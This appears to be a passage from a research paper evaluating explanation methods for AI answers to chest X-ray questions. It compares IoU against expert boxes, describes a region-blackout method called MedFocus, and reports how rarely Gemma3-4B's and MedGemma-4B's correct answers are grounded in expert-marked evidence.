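| Prompting with MedSAM | 37.6 | 8.3 | 21.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Gradient-weighted attention had the highest IoU of the existing methods on two of the three collections, but it did so by marking almost the entire X-ray. Its boxes covered 99.9–100% of the experts' boxes, and its IoU is the share of the image that the experts' boxes fill. Marking the whole X-ray is therefore a baseline that needs no explainer, and its average IoU is about 26% over all the direct answers.

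Most existing methods fell below that baseline partly because of how the researchers turned maps into boxes. They kept only the top 10% of each map's non-zero values, although the experts' boxes in ImaGenome fill about 39% of the image. When they tuned this threshold for three of the methods, average IoU rose from 13–20% to 25–26%, which is about the same as marking the whole image and below MedFocus's average of 38%.

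MedFocus blacks out one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung or the heart, and measures how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. It does the same for four pairs of regions, such as both lungs, and reports the region or pair with the largest effect. Blacking out the reported area lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, compared with 0.57 for an area of the same size elsewhere, so the effect doesn't come just from damaging the picture.

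MedFocus's lead on ImaGenome is less impressive than it looks, because its list of regions comes from ImaGenome's own annotations. On VinDR-CXR, it scored only slightly higher than occlusion, and a smaller share of the area it marked was inside the experts' boxes (16%, compared with 22% for occlusion). It tends to mark a whole lung when the finding is a small nodule.

The three checks establish that an answer needs something inside the expert's box. But a model may use only part of the box, and a precise map of that part would get a low IoU. Xiong and colleagues also note that the checks can exclude answers based on global cues, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. MedGround-Bench can't show whether an explainer would expose a shortcut, because the checks discard answers that depend mainly on something outside the box. GridVQA-X was designed to test whether explainers expose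 shortcuts.

Medical images add experts' judgements about where the evidence is, and findings that range from a small nodule to disease in both lungs. Correct answers about these images can rarely be tied to that evidence. On ImaGenome, Gemma3-4B answered about 85% of the questions correctly when it answered directly, but only 3.0% of its answers passed all three checks. MedGemma-4B, a related model with medical training, answered 58% correctly, and 19.9% of its answers passed all three checks.
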